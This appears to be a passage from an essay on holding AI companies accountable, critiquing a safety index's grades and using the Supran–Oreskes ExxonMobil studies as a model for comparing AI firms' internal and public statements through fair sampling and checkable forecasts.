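The grades are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the published report labels OpenAI's score a C in one place and a C+ in another. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers add their own safeguards. The index also treats a shortage of leaks as a sign of a healthy culture, on the theory that staff have settled problems internally, but there would also be few leaks if staff were frightened.

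### How researchers measured the gap at ExxonMobil

Climate researchers have compared ExxonMobil's private and public statements much more systematically. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) sorted 187 documents by how easily the public could see them and coded whether each one accepted or doubted human-caused warming. Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones accepted human-caused warming, but only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did.

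To make the comparison fairer, both researchers separately coded a random fifth of the documents, and they agreed about 90% of the time. They also excused doubts that were reasonable at the time. For example, they counted doubt about whether people were causing the warming against the company only if it was expressed after 1995, when the United Nations' climate panel concluded that people were.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared old temperature forecasts with the warming that followed, adding a test that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of tone. They found 16 forecasts in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and converted the graphs into numbers to make the comparison. They also measured warming relative to the build-up of greenhouse gases, so that a wrong guess about future emissions wouldn't count against a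 scientist who understood the climate.

Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the measure. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government scientists predicted 0.19°C. The company scientists' range of uncertainty excluded zero human-caused warming. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

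This is stronger evidence than a damning memo because the forecasts were specific, turned out to be right, and could be compared with outside scientists' work. ExxonMobil couldn't plausibly dismiss them as one frustrated employee's opinion. But Supran and colleagues had only the internal documents that journalists, archivists and the company had released, which must be a small part of what the company wrote in 25 years. The sample could therefore be unrepresentative, although ExxonMobil itself supplied many of the documents.

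ExxonMobil objected that the 2017 study covered less than 3% of the company's newspaper advertisements and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that most of the advertisements had nothing to do with climate. They then extended the analysis to 1,448 advertisements and reported that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since both researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and ExxonMobil paid for a critical review of their work. But they could settle much of the argument by coding more documents, which isn't possible when the only evidence is a single leaked memo.

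### What an AI version would need

ExxonMobil publicly doubted a danger that its scientists accepted, but the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warn the public about AI. A study that coded these two companies' documents for whether they call AI dangerous would probably find only a small gap between private and public statements. Researchers should instead code what each company says it would do about the danger, such as whether it would delay a release and what would make it stop. They could then compare these statements across staff memos, board papers, lobbying drafts, prospectuses and blog posts from the same months.

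Researchers would also need measured results to check the companies' forecasts against, as the climate researchers had with temperatures. Nobody can check a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe until it is too late, but companies make many smaller predictions. Researchers could compare internal forecasts of a model's abilities with its later test results, or the share of chips a company promised with the share recorded in its accounts. To be fair, they would have to judge each public statement by what the company knew at the time, as the climate researchers did with early doubts.

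The hardest requirement to meet is a fair sample. Documents from leaks and lawsuits aren't a fair sample, because somebody chose them for being damning. An evaluator inside the company could draw conversations at random and give them to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. With 200 conversations, the evaluator could estimate the share that contradicts a public promise to within about seven percentage points. The company would have to keep its messages, including those now set to disappear, and let the evaluator publish the result, whatever it was.

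METR has compared the internal and public versions of one document, Anthropic's August report. The climate researchers couldn't make a similar comparison for Exxon until journalists uncovered the company's early warnings in 2015, 38 years after the first of those documents. An evaluator could repeat METR's comparison every few months, early enough for the company to correct what it has told the public.
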